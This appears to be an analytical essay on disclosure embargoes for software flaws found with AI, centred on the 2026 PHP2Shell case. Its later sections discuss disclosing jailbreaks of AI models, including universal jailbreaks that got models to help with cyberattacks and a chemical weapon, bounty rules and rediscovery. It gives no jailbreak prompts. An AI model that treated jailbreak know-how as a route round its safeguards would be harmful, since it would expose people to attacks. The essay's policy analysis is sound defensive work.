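The match is less informative than it looks. VulnCheck got 1.4% by dividing the 495 flaws first known to be exploited in the first half of 2026 by all the CVEs published in those six months. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) shows that about 30% of the 495 had been public for more than a year. Of the CVEs published in that half-year, attackers exploited only about 0.6% within 31 days. Neither figure is a fair comparison, because the AI-found flaws had varying amounts of time to attract attacks. A better comparison would match each AI-found flaw with another of the same age in similar software.

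VulnCheck's other figures are consistent with Mosk's. Attackers exploited about 200 flaws within 31 days of publication, compared with 196 in 2024 and 194 in 2025. Newly exploited flaws rose by 10% from the previous six months, while published CVEs rose by 45%.

Garrity calls AI bug finding "overhyped relative to the evidence available today", but warns that proof of exploitation often appears long after publication. The Next Web's *AI is finding twice as many software flaws. Almost none get exploited* (2026) notes that the large AI programmes ran for only part of the period. Glasswing started in April, and similar efforts by Microsoft and OpenAI started in May.

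Both lists also leave out the flaws that matter most for rediscovery, those that attackers find with AI, because attackers do not seek credit in the CVE catalogue.

### Google's figures on speed and severity

*Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026), published by Google Threat Intelligence Group on 30 September, is more worrying. According to Greig (2026), in *Google*, Google counted 141 flaws that were both disclosed and exploited in the first eight months of 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025. The monthly average rose from 10.5 to 18.

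Most of the increase came from flaws that were already public. *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says* (Mascellino, 2026) reports an average of eight zero-days a month in 2025 and 11 in 2026. Exploitation of public flaws therefore rose from about 2.5 a month to seven. The zero-day increase depends heavily on August, which had 22. Without that month, the 2026 average is about 9.4.

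Google suggests that attackers may find it easier to have AI study patches and published exploit code than to look for new zero-days, but it has not measured how many of the attackers used AI. Attackers can act within days of a disclosure, whatever tools they use. For example, an AI agent from the company Hacktron found a flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-access software that let outsiders run commands without logging in. One group of attackers was exploiting it within four days of disclosure, and five more groups were doing so within seven.

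These figures differ from VulnCheck's count of early attacks, which stayed flat, partly because Google included July and August. Google and VulnCheck also count different flaws. A third of the exploited flaws VulnCheck counted were in website publishing systems, many of them in WordPress plugins.

Google also found that AI-discovered flaws tend to be more serious. Half of the flaws it attributed to AI allowed remote code execution, compared with 26% of other flaws. Remote code execution lets an attacker run programs on someone else's machine over a network. Markovic (2026) draws the conclusion stated in the paper's title, *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want*.

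Google rated 58% of AI-found flaws as medium risk, compared with 28% of other flaws, but the share rated high was about the same in both groups, at 3% or 4%. Google thinks the difference arises largely because researchers often point their agents at critical software. These ratings measure what an attacker could do with a flaw, not whether any attacker has found it. Google also says that public records undercount AI-found flaws, and it treats confirmed attacks on these flaws as an early sign rather than an established trend.

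*Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that the number of high-risk flaws disclosed each month, whoever found them, rose from 131 in January to 350 in August, but they still made up only 3% of all disclosures. A large number of disclosures also doesn't necessarily mean that attackers are using the flaws. *ИИ меняет поиск уязвимостей* (Antipov, 2026) reports that about 5,000 CVEs published from January to August mentioned the Linux kernel, and that Google saw no zero-day attacks using any of them.

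Google's figures therefore support installing fixes faster and keeping fixes private until release. They are much weaker evidence that attackers are finding flaws during embargoes.

### A negative time to exploit

The Zero Day Clock project tracks the time from a flaw's public disclosure to the first detected attack that uses it. *AI closes vulnerability window as zero-day exploits surge* (Geenens, 2026) reports that the average fell from 21.5 days in 2025 to minus eight hours on 23 July 2026, which means that the first detected attack came, on average, eight hours before disclosure.

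Geenens, an executive at the security company Radware, infers from this that most of the flaws were zero-days. As with Google's *M-Trends* average, that doesn't follow. If attackers started using nine flaws ten days after disclosure and a tenth 100 days before, the average would be minus one day, even though only one of the ten was a zero-day. A median would be less sensitive to a few flaws exploited long before disclosure.

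The average also leaves out the great majority of flaws, which attackers never use. It can make recent attacks look faster than they are, too. On 23 July, a flaw disclosed on 1 June could have a delay of at most 52 days, because slower attacks had not happened yet. If the Clock groups flaws by year of disclosure, its 2026 average will probably rise as slower attacks become known. Mosk's fixed windows avoid this problem.

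Geenens also cites a more direct figure from the Clock, that over 80% of exploited flaws were zero-days. Other sources give very different shares.

| Source | Exploited flaws counted | Share already under attack at disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Geenens, Zero Day Clock | Tracked as of 23 July 2026 | Over 80% |
| Greig and Mascellino, Google | Disclosed January–August 2026 | About 61% |
| Mosk, Glasswing firms | Published January 2024–March 2026 | 57% |
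| Mosk, Chinese firms | Published January 2024–March 2026 | 25% |
| Garrity, VulnCheck | First known to be exploited January–June 2026 | 23% |

Different definitions explain part of the spread. Google Threat Intelligence Group counts a flaw as a zero-day if attackers used it before a patch was publicly available, while VulnCheck uses the date of the CVE entry. VulnCheck's share is low partly because its data include old flaws that attackers have only recently started to use. The direction of change also differs by source. The Clock's share has risen, but VulnCheck's fell from 29% in 2025, and Google's averages imply a fall from about 76%.

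None of these shares measures how often attackers break an embargo. In many zero-day attacks, only the attackers know about the flaw, so there is no report to keep secret and no deadline to shorten.

### Attacks on flaws that defenders already knew about

Google's figures give a rough upper limit on the share of flaws that attackers were caught using during an embargo. At 11 zero-days a month, about one in 700 of the flaws disclosed in 2026 was known to be under attack before a patch came out, and many of those zero-days had no embargo.

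If flaws typically stayed private for 30 days, and others found them at the fast rate used earlier (a third within 90 days), someone would rediscover about 13% of them in that time. Detected attacks would then account for only about 1% of rediscoveries. The share could be this low because nearly all the finders are friendly, because attackers seldom use what they find, or because the fast rate is far too high for an ordinary flaw.

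The other possibility is that most attacks go unnoticed. If 1% of finders are hostile, a 90-day embargo at the fast rate leaves users exposed for about 0.2 days instead of 16. If defenders catch only one such attack in ten, the figure is about two days. Detection is patchy. VulnCheck runs deliberately vulnerable machines to attract attackers, and in the first half of 2026 it saw attackers use 61 of the flaws in its catalogue against them. Only 12 of those flaws were in CISA's catalogue. A flaw that a spy uses carefully against a few people is much less likely to appear in either.

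The evidence so far suggests that finding and fixing many more flaws did not lead to a large increase in attacks, at least while defenders had the better model. It does not show whether 30 days of secrecy is safer than 90, because none of these studies compares embargoes of different lengths.

To do that, researchers would need three dates for each of many flaws: when the maintainer received the private report, when the fix came out and when the first attack began. Mosk's data include a partial substitute for these, the date someone reserved the CVE number. Attacks that began between that date and publication would be candidates, although sometimes the attack prompted the reservation. The reported attack on PHP before its October fix shows why researchers would need to check each case by hand.

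The comparison would also need many embargoes. Suppose attackers use 1% of flaws during a 90-day embargo and a third as many during a 30-day one. Researchers would need about 2,300 embargoes of each length for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Anthropic had sent more than 5,000 reports by November, so the largest finders could supply a sample of that size. If the true 90-day rate is closer to Google's one in 700, researchers would need about 16,000 embargoes of each length.

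The attack dates would be the hardest to get. Once a flaw is public, security companies and large network operators can search their stored traffic for earlier attempts to use it. If they did this for every flaw in the sample, not just those they already suspected had been used, they would find some attacks that nobody noticed at the time. They would still miss attacks on organisations that don't store their traffic.

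## The PHP flaws of October 2026

Maintainers and finders rarely publish enough dates for outsiders to judge an embargo, but they have done so for two flaws in PHP, a programming language that about 70% of websites use. The flaws are nicknamed PHP2Shell, and under the right conditions they let an outsider run code on a web server without a password. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempt Detected Four Days Before Disclosure* (Poireault, 2026) reports that both come from mistakes in how PHP handles memory when something goes wrong, and that they affect versions going back to PHP 5.4.

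### A fix that stalled

The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) gives the maintainers' account. In 2024 the security company Quarkslab carried out PHP's first outside audit in years. While fixing a problem Quarkslab reported, a PHP developer noticed signs of another. If a request ran out of memory at the wrong moment, PHP could later treat half-prepared data as valid. The security team suspected that an attacker could exploit this but found no way to do so, and other problems looked more urgent.

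The team developed several possible fixes, but each had a serious drawback, such as breaking existing programs or requiring changes to many add-ons that other people maintain. The team made decisions by consensus, feared choosing the wrong fix and had few developers who knew this part of PHP well. Work stopped and restarted over months. The Foundation calls the delay "a structural failure" and says the team is moving to majority decisions.

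Earlier in 2026 the Foundation helped scan PHP with Anthropic's Claude Mythos, but it does not credit that scan with finding either flaw. On 30 July the security firm Calif began a new audit under OpenAI's Patch the Planet. On 11 August a Calif researcher reported a working attack with the same root cause as the 2024 problem. OpenAI reported that root cause the same day, and the cloud security company Wiz sent a report on 24 August. The repair was the Foundation's top security priority from 11 August, and people eventually worked on it around the clock and through weekends. The fix came out on 21 October, 71 days after Calif's report.

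### How independent the finders were

At least five parties found the flaw or signs of it before the fix, and a sixth tried to exploit it. They did not all have the same starting point.

| Who | When | Starting point |
|---|---|---|
| PHP developer | 2024 | Fixing another problem from an audit |
| Calif | 11 August 2026 | An audit in OpenAI's programme, using OpenAI's model |
| OpenAI | 11 August 2026 | Its own work, while running the same programme |
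| Wiz | 24 August 2026 | Its own research |
| Chainguard | 16 October 2026 | A hint that something was coming in PHP |
| Unknown attacker | 17 October 2026 | Unknown |

The PHP Foundation describes OpenAI's report as independent of Calif's. That may be true in the sense that neither told the other, but Calif used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI had made the firm a partner for finding flaws and coordinating their disclosure. Their reports on the same day are therefore weak evidence that someone unconnected to them would have found the flaw. The origin of Calif's report is also a little unclear, because Calif credited another researcher with the initial discovery and an exploit, according to *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* (Greig, 2026).

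Wiz's discovery is much better evidence. OpenAI says Wiz found both flaws independently, and nobody has reported that it had a hint. If Calif and OpenAI count as one finder, Wiz was the next, 13 days later. The chance of someone rediscovering a given flaw that soon is about 6% at the fast rate used earlier and about 0.2% at RAND's slow rate. A single famous flaw is not enough to establish which rate is typical, and PHP was getting unusual attention that summer, but rediscovery this soon would be very surprising if the slow rate still applied to popular open-source software.

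*Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo* (Eric L. Barnes, 2026) summarises a post by Dan Lorenc, chief executive of Chainguard, which supplies ready-built versions of open-source software. On Friday 16 October, one of the original researchers told Chainguard that something was coming in PHP. That night, Lorenc's team found the same issue with its own tools and a frontier AI model, using a basic prompt to look for bad vulnerabilities in PHP. The next day, the company received the full details and confirmed that some of its findings matched.

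This was prompted rediscovery, though the prompt was much vaguer than a published fix. Anyone who saw the hint knew that PHP contained a flaw serious enough to discuss in advance, so they knew which program to examine and had reason to keep looking, but they did not know where the flaw was. Lorenc did not say how many runs the search took or how many of the other findings were false alarms. Without those numbers, it is hard to know how well an attacker with the same model and no hint would have done.

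Lorenc also said that building an exploit had taken little effort. But Wiz's researchers said that proving the flaws were exploitable took "an exceptionally complex chain of steps", according to *AI uncovers massive flaw in web's foundational code* (Sabin, 2026). Both descriptions may be accurate if a model can now do most of those steps. Chainguard may also have built a less reliable exploit than Wiz did.

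### The leak and Chainguard's early release

PHP and its partners had planned to publish on 22 October. On 20 October, a user of the forum Hacker News, citing a "reliable source", wrote that two PHP flaws of the highest severity would be announced. The post spread, and the security company watchTowr then confirmed that the flaws were real, according to Threat Landscape's *PHP Core RCEs CVE-2026-109618 and CVE-2026-109619 Leak Early* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Devastated forum user who accidentally broke the PHP news embargo comes clean* reports that the user had not known about the embargo.

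The flaws' CVE identifiers were circulating by about 15:00 UTC on 20 October. PHP announced that fixes were coming and moved the release forward to 14:00 UTC the next day, while software distributors were still preparing their packages. Moussouris writes that half an hour later Calif mistakenly posted a video of its exploit. Calif deleted the video, but copies spread, and the Foundation believes they helped people develop exploits faster.

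The leak also helped some users. Knowing only that PHP had a severe flaw, operators took hundreds of websites offline before they could install a fix. These included French government sites and some Wikipedia services.

Chainguard published software images containing the fix at 07:41 UTC on 21 October, more than six hours before the planned release. Like other distributors, it had received the patch in advance under the embargo. Lorenc said it published early because his team had found and exploited the flaw easily, a lot of information was already public, and several security vendors in the disclosure group had confirmed seeing exploits in use. He argued that disclosure guidelines allow early release in such a case, and added that anyone, not just paying customers, could download the images.

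The Foundation objected that attackers could now study the fix while every other PHP user was still waiting for it. Nils Adermann, the board member who wrote its statement, said close to 100 vendors had been working to the agreed date and that Chainguard had acted without talking to the PHP team. Lorenc says he notified the group immediately. Barnes notes that neither man says exactly who was told, or when. Barnes thinks the decision was wrong because someone is always probing for flaws, so probing alone cannot justify ending an embargo.

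Barnes is probably right about the balance of benefits. Only sites that could switch to Chainguard's images within six hours gained any protection, and most PHP sites presumably could not. It is harder to show that the early release did much damage. GreyNoise's *PHP2SHELL Activity 2026* (2026) dates the first related activity on the company's sensors to 08:36 UTC, 55 minutes after Chainguard's release, but Amazon's sensors had recorded attempts since about 02:00.

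The official release brought a much larger increase. Cloudflare, which filters traffic for many websites, saw thousands of attempts in the ten hours before the release and tens of thousands in the 45 minutes after it, so the hourly rate probably rose more than tenfold.

### Whether attackers had a working exploit

After the fixes came out, Amazon reported that somebody had tried to exploit the flaws on 17 October against one of its honeypots (decoy systems that record attacks). Amazon suspected a malicious attacker because the attempt came through a commercial anonymisation network, but researchers use such networks too, so this is only modest evidence. Amazon does not know how the sender learned of the flaws or whether the attack would have worked on a real system.

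By the time of the release, the Foundation's security team had checked several supposed exploits circulating online on 20 October and found none that worked. This is consistent with Amazon's report, because the team examined code that people had shared, while Amazon recorded traffic that one party had sent to Amazon's decoy. That traffic could have come from a private exploit or from a public one that failed. Neither finding shows whether an attacker could have broken into a real server before 21 October.

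Lorenc wrote that vendors had confirmed exploits in the wild. Adermann disputed this, replying that the vendors had reported only people probing and trying to exploit the flaws. Amazon's records support Lorenc in showing that attempts had begun, but they do not show that any had succeeded.

The source of the 17 October attempt matters more for the wider argument. If a criminal found the flaw unaided, this would be one of the few documented cases of hostile rediscovery during an embargo. But the attempt came a day after Chainguard got its hint, when many people already knew about the flaws. A leak, or a tester using an anonymous connection, would explain it at least as well.

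Successful attacks took longer to appear. By 28 October GreyNoise had counted more than 209,000 attempts but only two successes against its vulnerable sensors, both that day and from the same address. CISA had added the flaws to its catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities on 26 October. *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network* (Corvin, 2026) reports that China-linked hackers used the flaws in attacks that compromised 24 firewalls and reached a network with ties to the US government. Even so, SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* suggests that the many attempts had not led to equally widespread break-ins.

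### A flaw published without a fix

On 23 October, two days after releasing those fixes, PHP disclosed another flaw, CVE-2026-115560, before it had a fix. The flaw could also let an outsider run code, but only on sites that combined uncommon settings with a particular kind of application code. PHP told operators to switch off a feature that tracks the progress of file uploads. It included the fix in a regular release on 19 November, 27 days after the disclosure.

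Security NEXT's *「PHP」にあらたな脆弱性、対象環境は限定的* (2026) reports that PHP's developers did not hurry to fix the flaw because they considered few sites exploitable, since several conditions had to coincide. They do not seem to have explained why they published the flaw before fixing it. One likely reason is that affected sites could protect themselves with a simple temporary measure, but only if somebody told them about it.

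The PHP project may also have doubted that the flaw would stay secret. According to a post reproduced in Intruder's *CVE-2026-115560*, the attack path is the same as PHP2Shell's. If so, the many people studying the earlier flaws could easily have found this one.

That possibility strongly affects whether publication was sensible. If the flaw had stayed private for 27 days at the fast rate, and every finder were hostile, affected sites would have been exposed for about 1.6 days on average. Publication exposed them for all 27 days unless they switched off the feature, so it reduced the average only if at least 94% of them did so immediately. But if outsiders had an even chance of finding the flaw on any given day, sites would have been exposed for about 25.6 days under secrecy, and publication would have reduced the average if just over 5% of them switched off the feature immediately.

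There appear to be no public reports of attacks on CVE-2026-115560 before its fix. On 26 October the French government's computer security team, CERT-FR, reported attempts to exploit the first two flaws and added the third to its alert, but reported no attempts to exploit it. This is mildly reassuring, but it covers only the first three days. Attackers also had little reason to exploit a flaw that affected few sites when PHP2Shell affected many more.

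### Comparison with the DNS flaw of 2008

Moussouris compares the PHP case with a flaw that the researcher Dan Kaminsky found in DNS, the system that turns website names into numerical addresses. In 2008 Kaminsky asked Moussouris, then at Microsoft, to help bring together the companies that had to fix the flaw. Moussouris describes this as the first attempt to coordinate a disclosure among so many parties.

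Kaminsky begged other researchers not to speculate in public until people had time to install the patches. The patches also fixed the flaw in a way that did not immediately reveal it. The details stayed secret for 13 days after the patches came out, until the security firm Matasano accidentally published them.

The PHP case also involved software that much of the internet depends on, a large group of vendors and an accidental publication. Moussouris thinks the research community has become too large for a polite request for silence to work, and that each additional person who finds a flaw makes a leak more likely. The Chainguard episode adds another problem, since Moussouris says that giving skilled people a hint amounts to disclosing the flaw.

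AI explains only part of the difference between the two cases. A forum post and a mistakenly published video could have spoiled an embargo in 2008 too. But a company's ability to find the flaw overnight from one vague remark seems new. Kaminsky's disguised patches would also be easier to see through now.

### What the four views can claim

Supporters of retention can point out that the flaws survived for many years, and that PHP's developers could not find a way to exploit the first signs they saw in 2024, so a more skilled agency might have had a valuable secret. But once AI-assisted audits began, two separate groups reported the flaw within 13 days of each other, even though it was complicated to exploit. PHP's enormous number of users would also weigh heavily towards disclosure under the US government's charter. The case offers no evidence that any agency held the flaw.

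The case supports having a disclosure deadline more strongly than it supports a short one. No outside finder had set a deadline in 2024, and a threat of publication might have forced the security team to choose a fix. In 2026, though, the repair took 71 days with people working on it full time. A 30-day deadline with Anthropic's 14-day extension would have ended on 24 September, 27 days before the fix, unless the finder granted an exception. The 60-day deadline that Google plans to introduce would have expired on 10 October. *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities* (Arghire, 2026) reports that the October fix for PHP2Shell was incomplete and had to be finished in the November release.

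Shortening the final stage of the embargo, when many vendors knew about the flaws, might have helped more than shortening the embargo overall. Secrecy lasted about two months and broke down in the last week. OpenAI's five-stage plan delays the widest notice until its fourth stage. But distributors were still packaging the fix when the news leaked, so giving them less notice would have left them less time to finish.

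Those who treat AI-found flaws as already public can cite Wiz's report and Chainguard's overnight discovery, but they cannot show that publishing on 11 August would have made users safer. If the attempt on 17 October was the first, attackers had four days before the fix. Immediate publication would have shortened that period only if it had produced a fix in under four days, which is hard to believe because the team had struggled with the problem since 2024. This argument is weaker if an attacker found the flaw earlier without being noticed. CVE-2026-115560 is a better example of when to publish early, because affected sites could protect themselves by changing one setting.

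The surge of attempts after the official release supports keeping a fix secret until everyone can get it. *How the security community found the PHP flaws* (Krazit, 2026) reports that the companies planned to do this. But they could not keep the secret that long, and even a perfect release would have left many sites unpatched. PHP's developers no longer fix versions older than 8.2, and Cisco's security researchers estimated that about half of the vulnerable systems might never receive a patch. Operators of those systems have to upgrade to a supported version or find other protection, and attackers now know what to look for.

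## Whether the argument applies to jailbreaks

The PHP maintainers wanted to keep flaws in PHP secret until users had a fix. A jailbreak may never have a complete fix, and the people it endangers are often not the model's users. If a jailbroken model helps someone attack a hospital's computers, the hospital can't protect itself by updating the model. Publishing a software flaw at least warns people who can switch off the faulty feature, whereas the likely victims of a published jailbreak can do much less with the warning.

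In June 2026, a reported jailbreak led Anthropic to take Claude Fable 5, one of the most capable public models, offline. Anthropic had just released the model, a restricted version of Mythos, when US officials heard that researchers at Amazon and several other companies had used a jailbreak to get its help with cyberattacks. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), by the Washington think tank CNAS, reports that the Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals from using the model because Anthropic did not immediately fix the jailbreak and disable access. Anthropic then withdrew it from everyone. The company called the jailbreak narrow and said it had seen only "verbal evidence", while the government called its source highly credible.

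Quartz (2026) reported in early July that the government had lifted the controls. Anthropic brought the model back with a new classifier, a separate AI system that detects and blocks dangerous requests. According to ThreatCluster's *Anthropic Launches Cyber Jailbreak Severity Framework for Fable 5 Safeguards*, the classifier stops over 99% of attempts to use the reported jailbreak.

### Whether a fix exists and whom it reaches

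WordPress's developers could correct the code that let outsiders insert database commands. But a model learns from examples which requests to refuse, and CNAS considers all models vulnerable in principle because none generalises perfectly from its examples. A fix for a jailbreak usually makes a known method fail most of the time. If 1% of attempts still succeed and the attempts are independent, someone who tries 100 times has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are probably not independent, and the AI company may suspend the account first.

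Google has said that fixing such problems "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) disagree in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, because some methods let a developer block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. Both have found jailbreaks themselves, and Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for developers and governments.

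The evidence so far gives each side some support. In January 2026 Anthropic reported that testers had spent more than 1,700 hours on its defences without finding a universal jailbreak, although they found narrower ones. Stronger methods of attack appeared the next month. In April the UK AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in six hours, and it later found a jailbreak for Fable 5 within hours. These results suggest that a good defence may not stay effective for long, but they don't show that the defences tested in January had failed, because the models were different.

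A hosted model runs on the company's own servers, so even a partial fix protects everyone as soon as the company installs it. Software users often have to install updates themselves, and many are slow to do so. Attackers can study a change to a hosted safeguard only by testing which requests now fail, whereas with open-source code they can compare the old and new versions line by line.

Neither advantage applies to an open-weight model. Anyone who has downloaded it can keep the vulnerable copy, and the developer can improve only the next version. A capable attacker can also retrain a copy to refuse less and so may not need a jailbreak, which limits the protection gained by keeping one secret.

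A jailbreak can also work on models that different companies trained separately, whereas a software flaw normally affects only one program or the products that share a faulty component. Barton-Cooper and Gleave treat this as a serious problem for disclosure but give no figure for how often it happens.

### Finding the same jailbreak or a different one

It is hard to say when two people have found the same jailbreak, because two differently worded inputs may exploit the same weakness. One practical test is whether a single fix stops both.

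No company appears to publish the number of duplicate jailbreak reports it receives, although some must track them to decide whom to pay. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) offered $25,000 to the first person with a universal jailbreak. Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* excluded issues the company already knew about. Such rules make rediscovery harder to measure, since someone who finds a jailbreak but expects to be second has less reason to report it.

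A one-week contest in February 2025 offers a rough substitute. It had eight levels, and 339 participants tried to get a demonstration version of Claude to answer questions about weapons at each one. HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* reports that four teams passed every level, one with a universal jailbreak and another with a nearly universal one. This shows that several teams could beat the same defence within days, but not whether any two used the same method.

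Many more people are probably looking for jailbreaks now. *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026) describes $300,000 in prizes for jailbreaking leading companies' models. Some of them are hostile. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains members to jailbreak models and that Russian cybercriminals have used jailbreaks.

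There may also be many jailbreaks to find. Research by one of the two found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models, using simple methods that were already public. Suppose a model has 100 that are equally easy to find, and a researcher has reported one. Someone else who finds one has only a 1% chance of finding the same one, so the reported jailbreak will probably stay secret for some time. But keeping it secret does little to stop this person, who already has another that works just as well.

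Rescorla doubted that fixing individual software flaws helped if the supply of flaws was practically endless. The same doubt applies to jailbreaks unless a fix blocks a large class of them. The danger to the public depends on how soon attackers find any jailbreak that gives them the same help, which may be much sooner than they find a particular one.

### How companies handle reports

*Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Woods and Li, 2025), the broadest survey of company rules, covers 264 AI vendors. Of these, 64% had some channel for reporting vulnerabilities, but only 18% explicitly mentioned AI vulnerabilities. Eleven vendors' policies mentioned jailbreaks, and only three of those accepted them as eligible reports. Vendors that excluded jailbreaks or similar problems said, among other things, that they could not fix them directly or reproduce them consistently.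 Google also argued that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session. That is true of the software, but the user may go on to harm other people.

The survey includes many companies that don't make general-purpose models, and the policies it covers date from 2025 or earlier. The table shows the main rules at three large developers since then.

| Programme | Does it accept jailbreaks? | Reward | Can the finder publish? |
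|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, public bug bounty | No, but it gives an email address for them | None | No terms for jailbreaks |
| Anthropic, weapons-related jailbreaks | Yes, from accepted applicants | Up to $25,000 in 2025 | Only with Anthropic's consent, even after a fix |
| Anthropic, cyber jailbreaks in Fable 5 | Yes, from anyone | None | Yes, after agreeing the timing |
| OpenAI, public safety bounty | No | None | No terms for jailbreaks |
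| OpenAI, biological-risk bounty | Yes, from accepted applicants | $50,000 for a universal jailbreak | No, under a non-disclosure agreement |
| Google, AI bug bounty | No, but it encourages reports inside its products | None | No terms for jailbreaks |

Anthropic's May 2026 policy gives the rules for its public bounty, and its *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* gives the 2025 reward. OpenAI (2026) excluded jailbreaks from its public safety bounty in March. In July, OpenAI (2026) made its biological-risk bounty permanent and doubled the top reward to $50,000. *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that OpenAI pays much more, up to $172,000, for the worst software flaws. SecurityWeek reported Google's exclusion of jailbreaks when Google launched its AI bounty in October 2025.

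OpenAI's agreement for the GPT-5.5 programme covered every prompt, model answer, finding and message. Anthropic's weapons programme likewise sets no date after which finders may publish, although Anthropic does set deadlines for flaws in other people's software.

Anthropic's Fable 5 programme is much closer to ordinary coordinated disclosure, because it requires no confidentiality agreement and lets finders tell other affected companies. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think government pressure explains the difference better than the size of the risk does. There is also a substantive difference between the two subjects. Defenders can use a cyber finding to repair software, while instructions for a biological weapon have few defensive uses. This is a reason to keep the instructions secret permanently, but not to hide the fact that a safeguard failed.

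People who report outside these programmes may get no answer. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) about a universal jailbreak, with partly hidden evidence that its model had given guidance on a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. iGuRu.gr's *Anthropic* (2026) carries a similar complaint from 5 December, in which a researcher says that a jailbreak he and staff at CERT described in July still works, and that Anthropic does not answer his emails. This is only his account, and outsiders can't easily check it without a public record of reports and fixes.

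### Rules for outside evaluators

Transluce, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, set a deadline of its own in the *Responsible Disclosure Policy* it published, dated August 2026. The policy separates security vulnerabilities from behavioural flaws. A security vulnerability must be clearly undesirable, give malicious users meaningful help in causing near-term harm, and have a specific, feasible fix. The category includes universal jailbreaks and other severe safeguard failures, such as those involving cyberattacks or biology.

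Transluce generally reports these to the developer first and publishes within 60 days, unless the two agree to wait longer because the developer is making a real effort to fix the problem. It may also tell other developers whose models could be affected.

Transluce decides case by case whether to give a developer advance notice of behavioural flaws in a model, such as flattery, manipulation and deception. It considers whether a fix is feasible, whether the developer is likely to make it in time, and whether secrecy would help the public. Telling people that a chatbot manipulates its users can help them choose a safer one and gives attackers little they can use.

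The policy is less clear about a universal jailbreak with no feasible fix. Transluce lists universal jailbreaks as security vulnerabilities, but its definition of a security vulnerability requires a fix to exist. Under a strict reading, jailbreaks that can't feasibly be fixed would count as behavioural flaws, which Transluce treats more openly. But an exception lets Transluce withhold details that would do more harm than good, especially for open-weight models that nobody can patch. Transluce may also have to depart from its policy when it has signed a developer's confidentiality agreement.

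Transluce wrote the policy to comply with AEF-1, an AI Evaluator Forum standard that sets minimum conditions for independent evaluations. AEF-1 requires evaluators to publish and follow a disclosure policy for vulnerabilities they find. A European standard, ETSI EN 304 223, places a similar duty on organisations that develop or operate AI systems, according to HackerOne's *Europe's New AI Security Standard*. These duties make the rules visible, but a company could still meet them with a policy that excludes jailbreaks.

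### Telling every affected developer

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Shayne Longpre, Ruth Appel and 32 co-authors, 2025) proposes a shared system for reporting AI flaws. Researchers would use standard reports and follow agreed rules of conduct. Developers would accept reports of a wide range of flaws and protect good-faith researchers from legal action. A coordination system would pass each report to everyone the flaw affected. *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (Longpre and Appel, 2025) presents this as a way to support independent researchers, who often examine systems without the developer's help.

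Parts of this system now exist. In July 2026 researchers from several American universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends AI flaw reports into CERT's existing process for software flaws. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind can also exchange information through an industry group, the Frontier Model Forum. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent clearinghouse that would also grade jailbreaks consistently, set a limited embargo and publish how long each developer takes to fix them. CNAS proposes a similar role for the US government.

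A clearinghouse would hold many working jailbreaks, making it an attractive target for thieves. But a jailbreak embargo could involve far fewer parties than the PHP embargo, which would make a leak less likely. The harder problem may be getting companies to respond. The researcher in iGuRu.gr's report apparently got no answer even with CERT staff involved.

### What openness requires

The main arguments for openness call for different kinds of disclosure. One is that a jailbreak may also work on other companies' models, which is a reason to give the details to those companies but not to the public. Another is that the public needs to be able to judge a developer's safeguards. For that, it needs to know how serious the failures are and how long repairs take, but it doesn't need a working jailbreak. This second argument is strong because companies currently grade most reports themselves and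 have a commercial reason to play them down.

Only the third argument, that others will find the jailbreak anyway, could justify publishing the method itself. This probably holds for skilled attackers, who can often find something equivalent. But publication also immediately gives the method to people who could not have found any jailbreak. Barton-Cooper and Gleave, who want much more openness, still oppose posting a powerful jailbreak before it is fixed. After a fix or a deadline, they would let researchers describe their work in general terms while keeping full prompts and harmful answers confidential.

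Developers also worry about jailbreaks passing from one person to another. In a report on its safeguards against weapons misuse, Anthropic lists finding a universal jailbreak and getting someone else's unpublished one as separate threats, though it considers both unlikely. Keeping jailbreaks secret reduces only the second threat.

In July, Anthropic published a draft scale for rating cyber jailbreaks. One of its four scores is "discoverability", which is highest for a jailbreak that is public or so easy to find that it is effectively public. On this scale, easy rediscovery makes a jailbreak more severe and so more urgent to fix. The Linux kernel's developers responded differently to easy rediscovery, by making AI-found bugs public.

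A jailbreak can score zero for discoverability because it takes months of specialist work to find, or because a trusted reporter is keeping it confidential. Confidentiality doesn't indicate how soon someone else will find it, since a criminal could find an easy jailbreak the day after a researcher reports it privately. Anthropic would do better to score the difficulty of finding a jailbreak separately, perhaps by asking other testers to look for the same weakness without a hint.

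Another of the scores measures how much help the jailbreak gives beyond tools attackers already have. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a software flaw from 2021. If a jailbreak had got a model to find the flaw before anyone else could, it would have been serious, but today it would score zero because every scanner detects the flaw. By the same reasoning, there is less reason to hide a jailbreak once freely available models give the same help without one.

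### Exposed days for hosted and downloaded models

The exposed-days calculation leads to different recommendations for the two kinds of model. The table assumes that every outside finder is hostile. The fast rate is the one used earlier for software flaws, and the last row is hypothetical. Nobody has published a rate for jailbreaks.

| What the finder does | Hosted model, fixed after 5 days | Downloaded model, first year without a fix |
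|---|---|---|
| Publishes at once | 5 exposed days | 365 |
| Reports privately, fast rate | 0.06 | 186 |
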